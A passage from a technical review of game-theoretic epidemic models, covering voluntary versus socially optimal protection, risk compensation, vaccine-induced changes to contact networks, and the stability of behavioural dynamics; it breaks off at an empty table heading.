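In the steady state, the average loss per person is cγ/β higher under voluntary choice than under the planner's solution. In the example, the losses are 1.025c and 0.525c, a difference of half the cost of complete protection. The loss under voluntary choice is slightly more than if everyone protected themselves completely all the time, so people gain nothing in the long run from being free to go without protection. *Rational Disinhibition and Externalities in Prevention* (Toxvaerd, 2019), a revised version of the model,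 again finds that people generally expose themselves too much.

Even this planner does not eradicate the disease, because when almost nobody is infected, complete protection for the whole population still costs the same but prevents very few infections. Toxvaerd sees no reason to intervene when prevalence is outside the range between the two critical levels. At 30 per cent in the example, individuals already protect themselves completely, as the planner would want. At 5 per cent, which is inside the range, they do not protect themselves at all, while the planner would still want complete protection.

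### Models in which private choices are efficient

If nobody recovers (γ = 0), the two critical levels are identical. Everyone goes unprotected until prevalence reaches that level, then everyone uses complete protection and nobody else becomes infected. Private choices are socially optimal in this case, and Toxvaerd applies this conclusion to HIV.

Two features of the model produce this result. Infection is permanent, so an individual weighs it as heavily as the planner does. People are identical and protection is perfect, so everyone becomes completely safe at the same moment, leaving nobody who could benefit from a neighbour's protection. Someone who started protecting herself earlier would slow the epidemic for others, but below the critical level even the planner finds the total benefit too small to make protection worthwhile.

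HIV probably does not fit these conditions. Condoms sometimes fail, people differ in how many partners they have, and young people keep entering the population at risk. The last point matters if the planner cares about these future entrants. *The Economics of Vaccination* (Chen and Toxvaerd, 2014) discusses a model by Mark Gersovitz in which population growth makes the planner's solution differ from private choices, because the planner, unlike present households, counts future generations.

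Toxvaerd finds that private choices are efficient in his model without recovery. The epidemic follows the same course in Geoffard and Philipson's 1996 model, but their model is not separate evidence of efficiency because, according to Toxvaerd, they neither distinguish the planner's choice from private choices nor calculate welfare explicitly.

Francis (1997), in *Dynamic epidemiology and the market for vaccinations*, reached a similar conclusion about vaccines. He found an externality in a static model, where people decide once, but none in a special case of a dynamic model, where they can vaccinate at any time. Chen and Toxvaerd restate this as a theorem with five assumptions: nobody recovers, the vaccine is perfect, people are identical, they can vaccinate at any time, and they live forever. Everyone then vaccinates as soon as prevalence reaches a critical level. As in the case of continuing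 protection without recovery, this leaves nobody who could benefit from another person's vaccination.

### Why the externality returns

Chen and Toxvaerd test each assumption in a population of three, one of whom is infected at the start. A susceptible person who does not vaccinate catches the disease in the next period with probability one half if one of the others is infected, and with certainty if both are. Suppose infection costs 1 per period and people value next period's costs at 90 per cent of today's. Under all five assumptions, both susceptible people vaccinate immediately if the vaccine costs less than 8.18. At costs from 8.18 to 9, each would vaccinate only once both of the others were infected. The planner would make the same choices in both cases.

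Dropping any one of the assumptions creates a range of costs at which nobody vaccinates although the planner would vaccinate at least one person. Their formulas give these ranges:

| Change to the model | Costs at which too few people vaccinate |
|---|---|
| Infected people have a 20% chance per period of recovering with immunity | 2.69 to 3.00 |
| The vaccine leaves a third of the infection risk | 1.78 to 1.92 |
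| One of the two susceptible people cannot afford the vaccine at any price considered | 8.18 to 8.52 |
| People can vaccinate only at the start | 8.42 to 8.66 |
| Everyone lives for three periods and does not discount the future | 1.38 to 1.50 |

When recovery is possible, an infected person may get well before infecting anyone, so it can be better to wait, and the value of waiting depends on what others do. People who have only one chance to vaccinate or a limited time to live must also consider other people's choices, because those choices affect future prevalence. An imperfect vaccine leaves vaccinated people at some risk, so they still benefit when others vaccinate. If one of two people cannot vaccinate, she benefits from the other's vaccination, but the other does not take that benefit into account.

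The ranges are narrow, but in a population of three each susceptible person has only one other person to protect. For the imperfect vaccine, Chen and Toxvaerd's example uses costs from 1.92 to 2.18. At those costs, the planner's choices differ from private ones only after somebody has been vaccinated, and nobody would be vaccinated under either. In the table's range, the choices differ from the start, so their conclusion still holds.

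They also contradict Francis on one point: he found that his result still holds when people differ, but in their example it does not. They stress that the five assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so private choices may be efficient even when some of the assumptions fail. Still, they find it hard to believe that any real disease satisfies all five, and this seems right. For example, at least two fail for masks against a disease from which people recover.

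*Type Heterogeneity under Private Information* (Amann and Alyousuf, 2026) uses a model without epidemic dynamics, in which people differ in how much an infection would harm them and each decides once whether to vaccinate. Suppose that harm is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and that the vaccine costs a quarter of the most vulnerable person's expected loss if nobody vaccinated. Half the population then vaccinates voluntarily, while the planner would vaccinate 59 per cent. If the vaccine fails in a fifth of recipients, voluntary coverage falls to 49 per cent and the planner's choice rises to 65 per cent. The gap widens because people whose vaccine has failed also benefit when others are vaccinated.

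### How large the externality is, and in which direction

Leeson and Rouanet argue in *Externality and COVID-19* that the externalities of infectious disease are less common and less severe than people often suppose. One reason they give is that people become more careful as infections rise, which limits risky behaviour. Another is that much of this behaviour takes place on private premises that people visit voluntarily.

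The running example supports the first reason when the cost of protection is low. At CP = 5, the average cost would be 12.6 if no susceptible person used protection. Voluntary choices lower it to 8.16 and the planner lowers it to 6.78, so voluntary choices achieve about three quarters of the possible saving. At CP = 12, they achieve only about a tenth. The argument about private premises is also limited, because a restaurant owner has reason to care about the safety of her customers, but less reason to care about the people they infect at home.

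Protection can also harm other people. *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination* (Chalub, Doutor and colleagues, 2024) models diseases such as chickenpox and rubella, which are usually mild in children but can be serious in adults. Vaccination slows the spread, so those who catch the disease tend to be older. In the model, the vaccine protects some recipients for life and the others only during childhood.

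With their illustrative values, a childhood case costs 15 per cent as much as an adult case. Suppose that half of all newborns receive a vaccine that gives lifelong immunity to only a fifth of its recipients. For every 100 people born, childhood cases fall from 57 to 26, but adult cases rise from 37 to 53. Total infections fall by 15 per cent, yet the disease costs society about 26 per cent more, even before counting the price of the vaccine. A planner would therefore prefer either a better vaccine or no vaccine. So the assumption that one person's protection always benefits others needs checking for each disease, especially when age affects its severity.

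### What a steady-state comparison leaves out

Comparing two steady states leaves out the cost of moving from one to the other. In the numerical example of Toxvaerd's model, the planner has to bring prevalence down from 13.1 to 0.6 per cent. Even if everyone protects themselves completely, this takes about three years, because people already ill recover at a rate of 1 per year. The average cost at first rises from 1.025c to 1.525c, and it stays above its old level until the end of the three years, when it drops to 0.525c. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the later gain easily outweighs the initial loss, but people who expect to leave the population within three years would only lose.

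The move is easier in the running example at CP = 5. Susceptible people are indifferent between wearing a mask and not, so if everyone starts wearing one, the average cost on the first day is still 8.16. It then falls as prevalence declines, taking about 18 days to get halfway to its final level. At CP = 15, the cost first rises from 18.6 to 19.3 and stays above its old level for about 12 days.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of getting people to comply. Under universal protection, a mask is worth only 2.44 per day to a healthy wearer, so at CP = 5 she would rather take it off. The planner's 6.78 does not include the cost of inspectors, advertising or raising taxes to pay for a subsidy. If these costs exceeded 1.38 per person per day, the voluntary equilibrium would be better.

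There may also be more than one steady state to compare. In *The Optimal Control of Infectious Diseases via Prevention and Treatment*, Rowthorn and Toxvaerd add treatment to the planner's choices and find that the best policy can then depend on how common the disease is at the start. Two countries with the same disease and the same costs might rightly aim for different long-run levels of infection, because the steady state with the lowest average cost may be too expensive to reach from where a country begins.

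## Checking whether better protection makes things worse

The comparison with the planner held the quality of protection fixed. When better masks or a drug that makes a disease less infectious reduce the danger of each exposure, people may take more risks, which is called risk compensation or disinhibition. They may also drop their own protection because other people's has improved. In several protection games, these responses are strong enough that better protection raises prevalence instead of lowering it, and in some of those games people end up worse off. These results depend on quite different assumptions, so a modeller who gets one of them should find out which assumption produced it.

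### Better masks in the running example

At CP = 5, prevalence in the running example is 22.7 per cent. If masks become better at stopping infected wearers from passing on the disease, so that βP falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the indifference prevalence of Satapathi and colleagues, CP/(L(1 − α)βP), rises to 25.3 per cent. If masks instead become better at protecting healthy wearers, so that α falls from 0.45 to 0.3, prevalence drops to 17.9 per cent. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured.

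In both cases, fewer healthy people wear masks. The unprotected share of susceptible people rises from 12 per cent to 26 per cent with better source control, and to 27 per cent with better protection of the wearer. The two improvements change the value of a healthy person's own mask in different ways.

A person wears a mask if her daily risk of infection without one is above CP/(L(1 − α)), which is 11.4 per cent. Better source control lowers her risk whether or not she wears a mask, so her own mask is worth less to her. People take their masks off until the risk is back at 11.4 per cent. Each infected person is now less infectious, so it takes more infected people to produce that risk. A lower α reduces the risk only for people who wear a mask, so it makes a mask worth more. The threshold for wearing one falls to a daily risk of 8.9 per cent, and prevalence settles at the lower level that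 produces this risk.

A new mask may improve both kinds of protection. As long as some susceptible people wear masks and others don't, prevalence falls if the product (1 − α)βP rises. A mask that lowers βP to 0.45 therefore reduces prevalence only if it also brings α below 0.39.

Large improvements in source control do reduce prevalence, as the following values for CP = 5 and α = 0.45 show.

| βP | Prevalence | Share of susceptible people unprotected | Average cost per person per day |
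|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 22.7% | 12% | 8.16 |
| 0.45 | 25.3% | 26% | 8.06 |
| 0.40 | 28.4% | 45% | 7.93 |
| 0.35 | 32.5% | 72% | 7.76 |
| 0.30 | 33.3% | 100% | 7.00 |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 100% | 4.20 |

Once βP falls to about 0.31, no healthy person wears a mask. Further improvement then lowers prevalence, because no more healthy people can stop wearing masks in response. But prevalence doesn't drop below its starting level until βP is below 0.26, roughly half its original value.

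The improvement from 0.5 to 0.45 raises prevalence if the cost of protection, CP, is between 2.2 and 12.2, and lowers it otherwise. At CP = 15, for example, no healthy person wears a mask before or after the change, and prevalence falls from 60 to 55.6 per cent.

The average cost falls all the way down the table, even where prevalence rises. At βP = 0.45, infections cost 4.04 per person per day, up from 3.64, but masks cost 4.02, down from 4.52. The better masks therefore make things worse only if we count infections and ignore the cost of masks.

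The rise in prevalence also depends on all susceptible people being alike, so that they are all indifferent between protecting themselves and not at the same prevalence. In Satapathi and Hota's network simulations, where people have between 1 and 20 contacts, prevalence falls as source control improves. A likely reason is that people with different numbers of contacts start protecting themselves at different levels of risk, so a small drop in risk changes the behaviour of only a few.

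### Drugs that lower infectivity

People who plan ahead can respond in the same way. Toxvaerd applies his model to preventive HIV drugs (pre-exposure prophylaxis) by lowering the transmission rate β for the whole population. Steady-state prevalence under voluntary choice is (ρ + γ)c/(β(h − c)), so it rises as β falls. In the earlier example, cutting β from 2 to 1.5 per year raises prevalence from 13.1 to 17.5 per cent.

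Toxvaerd concludes that average welfare in the steady state is lower than before. In this example, the average loss, c(1 + ρ/β), rises only from 1.025c to 1.033c, or by less than 1 per cent.

Talamàs and Vohra (2020), in *Free and perfectly safe but only partially effective vaccines can harm everyone*, argue that in such models a less infectious disease cannot reduce anyone's welfare in the steady state, because the risk from each exposure ends up the same as before. This is compatible with the fall in average welfare, which happens only because more people are ill. Healthy people are exactly as well off in the new steady state as healthy people were in the old one, and the same is true of ill people.

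People also gain before the disease reaches its new steady state. When the drug arrives, prevalence is below its new critical level, so everyone stops protecting themselves until prevalence rises to that level, which takes about a year in the example. They save the cost of protection during that year, and their total discounted loss falls by about half a per cent. If the disease was at its voluntary steady state when the drug arrived, nobody alive at that time can end up worse off. In that steady state, a healthy person was no better off than if she had protected herself completely forever, and she can still do that at the same cost.

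The 2010 paper calls the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, and the abstract of Toxvaerd's 2019 version reports that overall welfare can fall. The argument above shows that welfare cannot fall in the 2010 model when the disease starts from its voluntary steady state. A modeller who wants to rely on the 2019 result would therefore need to check which starting point and assumptions it requires.

A rise in prevalence is not necessarily a mistake either. Toxvaerd's planner also accepts more disease when infectivity falls (0.8 instead of 0.6 per cent in the example), because each exposure is less dangerous and protection is still burdensome.

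Lower infectivity raises prevalence only if people were already protecting themselves. If c is above h(β − γ)/(β + ρ), nobody does, and lower infectivity reduces prevalence as it would in a model without behaviour. In the example, people stop protecting themselves entirely once the drug has cut transmission by 37 per cent. Prevalence is then about 21 per cent, and it falls back to its original level when the cut reaches 42 per cent.

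### Choosing partners

In the models so far, people decide how much to protect themselves but meet others at random. Talamàs and Vohra let people choose whom to meet, and show that a free and perfectly safe vaccine can then make everyone worse off.

Talamàs and Vohra's simplest model has equal numbers of men and women, who each value up to two partners of the opposite sex. A partnership forms if both people want it. Each person then catches the disease from outside with probability q, independently of the others. Each partnership transmits the disease with probability p, and anyone linked to an infected person through transmitting partnerships becomes infected too. A network is stable if nobody gains by dropping partners and no two people would both gain by becoming partners, even if they could drop other partners at the same time. Talamàs and Vohra prove that, if a first partner is valuable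 enough, only separate couples or rings of four, in which everyone has two partners, can be stable.

The key step concerns two couples, Ann and Bob, and Chloé and Dane. If Bob and Chloé get together, infection can spread between the couples through them, so if either Ann or Dane is infected, the other is more likely to be infected too. A partnership between Ann and Dane adds risk only when exactly one of them would otherwise be infected, which is now less likely. One risky partnership therefore makes the other more attractive, so the two are strategic complements.

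In the numerical example, a first partner adds 40 to a person's payoff, a second partner adds 8.8, an infection subtracts 80, and q is 25 per cent. Suppose p is 0.6 before the vaccine. If Bob and Chloé got together, each one's risk of infection would rise by 13.9 percentage points. That would lower each one's expected payoff by 11.1, more than the 8.8 a second partner adds, so the couples stay separate.

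A vaccine that is 20 per cent effective lowers p to 0.48. The extra risk is now 10.8 points, a loss of 8.6, so Bob and Chloé get together. The loss for Ann and Dane is then only 7.9, so they get together too. The harm from the denser network outweighs the benefit of a weaker infection, as the following table shows. Its figures are calculated from Talamàs and Vohra's formulas.

| Vaccine efficacy | p | Network | Probability of infection | Expected payoff per person |
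|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 0.60 | Couples | 36.3% | 11.0 |
| 10% | 0.54 | Couples | 35.1% | 11.9 |
| 20% | 0.48 | Ring | 48.3% | 10.2 |
| 30% | 0.42 | Ring | 44.9% | 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.30 | Ring | 38.5% | 18.0 |

Everyone is worse off only if the vaccine's efficacy is between about 18.5 and 23 per cent. With a weaker vaccine, the couples stay as they were and are slightly safer. People are better off overall with a stronger one. At 30 and 50 per cent they are infected more often than without a vaccine, but they value their second partner more than avoiding the extra risk.

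The harmful range depends on the starting point. If p starts at 0.5 and people live as couples, the range is about 2 to 14 per cent, so the 10 per cent vaccine, which was harmless in the table, would leave everyone worse off.

Talamàs and Vohra extend the argument to diseases such as COVID-19 by modelling people who value any number of contacts and form closed groups. If the disease becomes slightly less infectious, everyone may move from groups of three to groups of four, for example. They prove that the larger groups leave everyone worse off if the transmission probability at which people switch is low enough. With q at 25 per cent, that probability must be below 0.51 for a move from three to four, and below 0.40 for a move from six to seven.

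The result disappears if people choose only how many partners to have and then meet them at random, provided the risk of infection is not extreme. Kremer had already given the reason: people would not take on more partners if the risk from each additional one had gone up. With random meetings, then, a free vaccine must leave each contact safer than before, and anyone who keeps the same number of contacts gains. (Kremer added that an imperfect vaccine might still harm everyone through its price and side effects.)

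Real contacts are neither random nor as carefully arranged as these rings. The result also depends on everyone switching at about the same efficacy, which happens because they all have the same preferences. If some people valued a second partner more than others did, people would probably change their networks a few at a time, and a small improvement in a vaccine would be less likely to harm everyone.

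### The epidemic version of Braess's paradox

Braess's paradox, from the study of traffic, is that adding a road can make everyone's journey longer when each driver picks the fastest route. In *Braess's Paradox in Epidemic Game*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in a game where a cheap form of protection competes with a vaccine.

Before each season of a flu-like disease, people in this game can vaccinate, which lowers their payoff by 0.4, use self-protection, which lowers it by 0.1, or do nothing. An infection lowers it by 1. The vaccine always works, whereas self-protection works completely with probability δ and otherwise not at all. After the season, each person looks at one randomly chosen neighbour and may copy that neighbour's choice. The higher the neighbour's payoff, the more likely the person is to copy the choice.

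Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,500 people on a grid for 1,000 seasons and averaged the results over 100 runs. When δ was below about 0.3, nobody used self-protection. As self-protection became more reliable between 0.3 and 0.4, it gradually replaced vaccination, more people caught the disease, and the total payoff fell. Above 0.4 nobody vaccinated, so further improvements in self-protection reduced infections. The same pattern appeared on random networks and in a population where everybody is in contact with everybody else.

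Infections can rise even when people do not copy each other. Suppose that people mix at random, R0 is 2.5, and everyone compares expected losses correctly. When δ is below 0.25, some people vaccinate, the rest do nothing, and 20 per cent of the population catches the disease each season. As δ rises from 0.25 to 0.43, people move from the vaccine to self-protection, and the share infected rises to 30 per cent. But everyone's expected loss stays at 0.4, because those who still vaccinate lose 0.4 and the others must do equally well or they would switch. The population has more illness but spends less on preventing it, much as in the running example.

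The fall in payoffs, by contrast, comes from the way people copy each other. With the simulation's settings, a vaccinated person who looks at a healthy neighbour using self-protection sees a payoff 0.3 higher than their own, and copies the neighbour with a probability of 95 per cent. An infected person who used self-protection and looks at a vaccinated neighbour sees a payoff 0.7 higher, and copies with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The second difference is more than twice as large but makes copying only slightly more likely.

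Self-protection can therefore keep spreading even when it is worse on average than vaccination. In a well-mixed population where people choose only between the two, it keeps replacing vaccination until its users' chance of infection reaches 48 per cent. At that point their expected loss is 0.58, compared with 0.40 for people who vaccinate. A modeller who finds that payoffs fall should rerun the game with people who compare average outcomes before concluding that self-protection is harmful.

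The effect can arise only if people have a vaccine to switch away from. It also depends on the vaccine being much more reliable than the alternative, because each person who switches then becomes more likely to infect others.

### Imperfect vaccines with several equilibria

Bauch and Earn's vaccination game has a single equilibrium because their vaccine is perfect. In *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a leaky vaccine and found that several equilibria can exist when R0 is above about 2.62. Below that value, an imperfect vaccine gives much the same results as a perfect one.

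Several equilibria are possible because a leaky vaccine reduces the risk at each exposure, while parents care about whether their child will ever catch the disease. If the disease is very common, a vaccinated child will be exposed to it so often that she will probably catch it anyway. When more people vaccinate, she is exposed less often, and the vaccine is more likely to keep her free of the disease for life. So over some range of coverage, parents have more reason to vaccinate when more of the population is vaccinated.

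Take a disease with an R0 of 5 and a vaccine that removes 70 per cent of the risk at each exposure and costs 27 per cent as much as the disease. The formulas of Augsburger and colleagues give the following lifetime probabilities of infection:

| Coverage | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 54.5% | 25.5 points |
| 100% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 29.2 points |

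The vaccine reduces the risk by 25.5 points if nobody vaccinates, which is too little to make it worthwhile, and by 29.2 points if everybody does, which is enough. Zero and full coverage are therefore both stable equilibria. A third equilibrium, at 41 per cent coverage, is unstable. Coverage falls to zero if it starts just below that level and rises to 100 per cent if it starts just above. A temporary scare that pushed coverage below 41 per cent could therefore end vaccination permanently, even if people later saw the risks correctly.

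The danger here comes from the vaccine's imperfection, and improving the vaccine helps. If its efficacy rises from 70 to 72 per cent in this example, the outcome in which nobody vaccinates is no longer an equilibrium. An all-or-nothing vaccine would not cause the problem either, because it cuts the lifetime risk by the same proportion at any coverage, so its benefit always shrinks as the disease becomes rarer.

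### Evidence on risk compensation

Ioannidis (2021), in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*, used a simple model to calculate how much vaccinated people would have to increase their exposure to lose the whole benefit of the vaccine. When infection is fairly unlikely, the increase is 1.25-fold for a vaccine of 20 per cent efficacy, 2.5-fold at 60 per cent, about 5-fold at 80 per cent, and between 20- and 30-fold at 95 per cent. By the same reasoning, a mask with α = 0.45 stops helping its wearer if she raises her exposure 2.2-fold.

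Ioannidis assumes that vaccines are all-or-nothing, which makes them look more robust to increased exposure when infection is common. If an unvaccinated person has a 10 per cent chance of infection, exposure must rise 6.6-fold to cancel the benefit of an 80 per cent effective vaccine. If that chance is 20 per cent or more, no increase in exposure can cancel the benefit, because only a fifth of vaccinated people can catch the disease. With a leaky vaccine, a 5-fold increase cancels the benefit however common infection is.

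Risk compensation seems to have been low with seat belts and HIV prevention. Ioannidis expected more of it after COVID-19 vaccination because people were eager to give up the strenuous precautions of the pandemic. But a British study, *Risk Compensation* (2026), found no strong evidence that vaccination reduced distancing across the population. In July 2021, during the vaccine rollout, participants placed figures on a screen at the distance they would keep from others, in two locations and three activities.

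Fully vaccinated people with more faith in the vaccine chose slightly shorter distances, an effect the study describes as small. Partially vaccinated and unvaccinated people with more faith in it chose greater distances. These are choices about figures on a screen, and people may act differently in a crowded bar. People also differ for reasons other than vaccination, since unvaccinated participants who intended to get the vaccine preferred shorter distances too.

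Ioannidis says the dominant view is that masks do not lead people to take more risks and may even remind them to be careful. He warns, however, that the effect may vary with circumstances. His summary of the debate gives no number to use in a model.

The evidence on HIV prevention is mixed. Talamàs and Vohra cite a 2007 review by Eaton and Kalichman, which found risk compensation for methods that people use before exposure and that place little burden on them. They also cite an analysis by Marcus and colleagues, which found none in iPrEx, a placebo-controlled trial of daily preventive pills. Participants who might be taking a placebo have less reason to feel safe than patients who know they have the real drug. Toxvaerd mentions a 2009 study by Cohen and colleagues that found signs of risk compensation among young men in Kenya.

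Other researchers have assumed various amounts of risk compensation and simulated the results. According to Toxvaerd, preventive HIV drugs were still beneficial in simulations by Abbas and colleagues in 2007 and Paltiel and colleagues in 2009. He objects that Abbas and colleagues equate lower prevalence with higher welfare. The simulations also take the change in behaviour as an input, so they cannot show how large it is.

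Small effects in such studies are evidence against strong risk compensation by the people who receive a vaccine or drug. They are much weaker evidence about the running example, where prevalence rises because healthy people respond to better masks on others. A trial that compares treated and untreated people in the same community can miss this response, because both groups face the same, lower risk from everyone else. To detect it, a study would have to compare communities with and without the better protection, and record how people who have not received it behave. Beyrer, McCormack and Grulich (2022), in *Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection as a Public Health Tool*, similarly distinguish the drugs' protection of individuals, which trials have shown, from their effect on whole communities, which researchers are still assessing.

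## Checking whether behaviour settles down

The results so far compare equilibria, so they are useful only if a population reaches its equilibrium. Nobody in the running example works out that 12 per cent of susceptible people should go without a mask. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, argues that players can't be expected to understand the whole game and correctly predict everyone else's choices, especially when there are many players. He instead assumes that people reconsider their choice only occasionally, and look only at current payoffs when they do. The modeller therefore has to check whether these separate adjustments lead to an equilibrium.

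### Three revision rules

A revision rule states how people switch between actions. Let g be the amount by which a susceptible person does better without protection than with it. If infected people protect themselves, g = CP − L(1 − α)βPy, which is 5 − 22y in the running example at CP = 5. It is positive below the indifference prevalence of 22.7 per cent and negative above it. Three common rules for the unprotected share zS are:

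- replicator: dzS/dt = zS(1 − zS)g
- Smith: dzS/dt = (1 − zS)g if g is positive, and zSg if g is negative
- logit: dzS/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−σg)) − zS

Under the replicator rule, each person occasionally compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and, if that person is doing better, imitates them with a probability proportional to the difference. A switch requires a protected and an unprotected person to meet, which is why the rate contains zS(1 − zS). Under the Smith rule, people compare their payoff with what the other action would give them, and switch at a rate proportional to the gain. They don't need to see anyone else taking that action.

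Under the logit rule, people usually pick the better action but sometimes make mistakes, and σ measures how rational they are. At σ = 0 they choose at random, so half go unprotected. At σ = 1, if going unprotected is worse by 2, 12 per cent of those who reconsider still choose it.

To complete the model, the modeller adds the earlier equation for prevalence, with βP as the average infectiousness b.

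The following table shows what happens near the equilibrium at CP = 5. Its figures are calculated from these equations, with time in days.

| Rule | Prevalence | Susceptible people unprotected | Path after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 22.7% | 12% | Swings of about 19 days, shrinking by half every 24 days |
| Smith | 22.7% | 12% | Swings of about 12 days, shrinking by half every 24 days |
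| Logit, σ = 10 | 23.6% | 13% | Depends on how often people reconsider |
| Logit, σ = 1 | 28.9% | 20% | Returns within about a week, without swings |

The logit equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium as σ grows but never reaches it, because some people are always making a mistake. Under the Smith rule, the steady states are exactly the Nash equilibria. The replicator rule also has the false steady states described earlier, in which everybody takes the same action.

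### Which equilibria are stable

An equilibrium is locally stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. It is globally stable if the population reaches it from any starting point with some disease and some people taking each action. Satapathi and colleagues prove that under the replicator rule exactly one equilibrium is locally stable for any given set of parameters, leaving aside borderline values. Which one it is depends on the recovery rate, as the running example at CP = 5 shows:

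| Recovery rate γ | Stable equilibrium | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.174 | All susceptible people protected | 1 − γ/0.225 |
| 0.174 to 0.386 | Some protected | 22.7% |
| 0.386 to 0.5 | None protected | 1 − γ/0.5 |
| Above 0.5 | No disease, no protection | 0 |

At each boundary, two equilibria meet and exchange stability (a transcritical bifurcation). For example, at γ = 0.174 the mixed equilibrium has an unprotected share of zero, so it coincides with full protection. Long-run prevalence therefore does not jump at any of the boundaries.

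The population takes longer to settle near a boundary. At CP = 2.44, just below the cost at which some people stop protecting themselves, a small unprotected group takes about five months to shrink by half. In a 100-day simulation, this group could easily look permanent.

Satapathi and colleagues also show that the stable equilibrium is globally stable once infected people all protect themselves, except when it is the mixed one. Their argument is that a lasting cycle would have to surround an equilibrium, and only the mixed equilibrium lies where a cycle could surround it. A short calculation covers this remaining case. Write y* and z* for the equilibrium values and consider

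V = −L[y* ln y + (1 − y*) ln(1 − y)] − [z* ln zS + (1 − z*) ln(1 − zS)].

V is smallest at the equilibrium. Differentiating it and substituting the two equations gives

dV/dt = −Lγ(y − y*)²/((1 − y)(1 − y*)).

V therefore falls whenever prevalence differs from y*. A cycle would have to bring V back to an earlier value, so cycles are impossible and the population settles at the mixed equilibrium. Dulac's criterion, a standard test for cycles, rules them out under the Smith and logit rules too, because mask-wearing cannot reinforce itself. At a given prevalence, a healthy person's payoff does not depend on how many other healthy people wear masks.

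### When behaviour is faster than the disease

News and daily test results can change behaviour within days, while prevalence may take weeks to respond. Satapathi and colleagues study the extreme case in which everyone immediately switches to the better action. In the running example, everyone protects themselves when prevalence is above 22.7 per cent, and no susceptible person does when it is below that level. A government that ordered distancing whenever prevalence passed a threshold would produce the same equation.

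Just above the threshold, prevalence falls by 2.6 per cent of its value per day. Just below the threshold, it rises by 18.6 per cent. Both changes push it back to the threshold, so it stays there. Engineers call this a sliding mode. To keep prevalence steady, the unprotected share must balance these two rates, so it must be 2.6/(2.6 + 18.6), or 12 per cent, the same as in the ordinary equilibrium. Prevalence reaches the threshold after 19 days if it starts at 60 per cent and after 12 days if it starts at 1 per cent.

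Fast imitation does not follow this smooth path. In simulations by Satapathi and colleagues, the swings became more pronounced as they made behaviour 10 and then 100 times faster. For small disturbances in the running example, multiplying the speed of the replicator rule has this effect:

| Speed of behaviour | Length of a swing | Size of next swing relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 days | 17% |
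| 1 | 19 days | 58% |
| 10 | 6 days | 84% |
| 100 | 2 days | 95% |

In every row, the size of the swings halves about every 24 days, because only the disease equation damps them. Faster imitation produces more swings in that time but does not make behaviour settle any sooner.

Larger disturbances cause another problem when people learn by imitation. Suppose that prevalence starts at 60 per cent, half of susceptible people are unprotected, and the speed is 1. Nearly everyone soon puts on a mask. Prevalence falls below the threshold after about 19 days, but by then there is hardly anyone without a mask to imitate. People keep their masks on for nearly eight weeks, and prevalence falls to about 14 per cent. Most people then take them off within a few days, and a week or so later prevalence is above 30 per cent. Under the Smith rule people don't need an example to copy, so fast behaviour stays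 much closer to the sliding mode.

The units of the payoffs also affect how fast people switch. Doubling CP, CU and L leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged but doubles the switching speed under the replicator and Smith rules. A modeller should therefore multiply these rules by a separate speed factor and fit it to data on how quickly people change their behaviour.

### When behaviour is slower than the disease

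In their conference paper, Satapathi and colleagues also consider habits that change slowly. Prevalence then stays close to the endemic level for the current amount of protection, and prevalence and protection gradually move together towards the equilibrium.

An exception arises if protection is at first good enough to suppress the disease. As people gradually abandon it, transmission passes the level at which the disease can spread again, but so few people are infected that prevalence stays near zero for some time. Satapathi and colleagues call this a bifurcation delay. They warn that ignoring the relative speeds of disease and behaviour can lead to inadequate or even counterproductive control measures. For example, an authority might take the quiet period as proof that protection is no longer needed. (This can't happen in the running example, where even universal protection does not suppress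 the disease.)

How quickly people change their behaviour can also determine whether a disease persists. Satapathi and colleagues simulated an SIRI disease that leaves people more vulnerable to reinfection. When 5 per cent of the population was infected at the start, prevalence always settled at 16 per cent. When 1 per cent was infected, the disease died out if behaviour changed at least ten times as fast as the disease, but prevalence settled at 16 per cent if the two had equal speeds. This is probably because half of the infected people started out unprotected, and slower changes in behaviour gave them longer to infect others.

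### Oscillations that never die out

In *SIS epidemics coupled with evolutionary social distancing dynamics*, Paarporn and Eksin use a model in which cycles can last forever. As in the distancing model of Maitra and colleagues, the transmission rate is β(1 − x) when a share x of the population distances. People imitate each other by the replicator rule. Their payoffs depend on prevalence and also directly on how many others are distancing.

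In the numerical example, β is 0.3 and the recovery rate is 0.2, so a third of the population is infected if nobody distances. With no disease, distancing lowers a person's payoff by 0.25 if nobody else does it and by 1.5 if everyone else does. If everyone were infected, distancing would raise the payoff by an amount that can also depend on what others do. Payoffs at intermediate prevalence are weighted averages of these two extremes.

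If the gain from distancing at full infection is a, the first person to distance gains a/3 and loses two thirds of 0.25. Distancing when nobody else does is therefore worthwhile only if a exceeds 0.5. Paarporn and Eksin prove that below this threshold, the state in which nobody distances is locally stable. They also prove that it is globally stable for most parameter values below the threshold, and their simulations suggest the same for the rest.

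In simulations above the threshold, the population can move directly towards an equilibrium with some distancing, approach it in shrinking swings, or enter a permanent cycle. When a is 2, the outcome depends on the gain from distancing at full infection if everybody else distances. The swings die out with a gain of 8 and continue with a gain of 15. According to the model's equations, the change happens at a gain of about 14.7.

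A higher gain makes distancing a strategic complement at a given prevalence. More distancing then leads to still more, until prevalence is so low that distancing is no longer worthwhile. The same reinforcement then drives distancing back down. The cycle lasts if this reinforcement is stronger than the damping from the disease. Social pressure to wear a mask could have such an effect, but Paarporn and Eksin do not estimate it from data.

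*Game-theoretic Social Distancing in Competitive Bi-Virus SIS Epidemics* (2025) applies the replicator rule to two competing viruses, in a model with five quantities to track instead of two.

### Noisy choices

Maitra and colleagues replaced imitation with the logit rule in the same kind of model and found that noise can stabilise states that are unstable under imitation. In their first example, β is 0.75 and the recovery rate 0.45, so R0 is 1.67. Distancing is never worth its cost to an individual, even at the highest prevalence the disease can reach. Imitators therefore all stop distancing and prevalence rises to 40 per cent. The outcome under the logit rule depends on σ:

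| Rationality σ | Share distancing | Prevalence |
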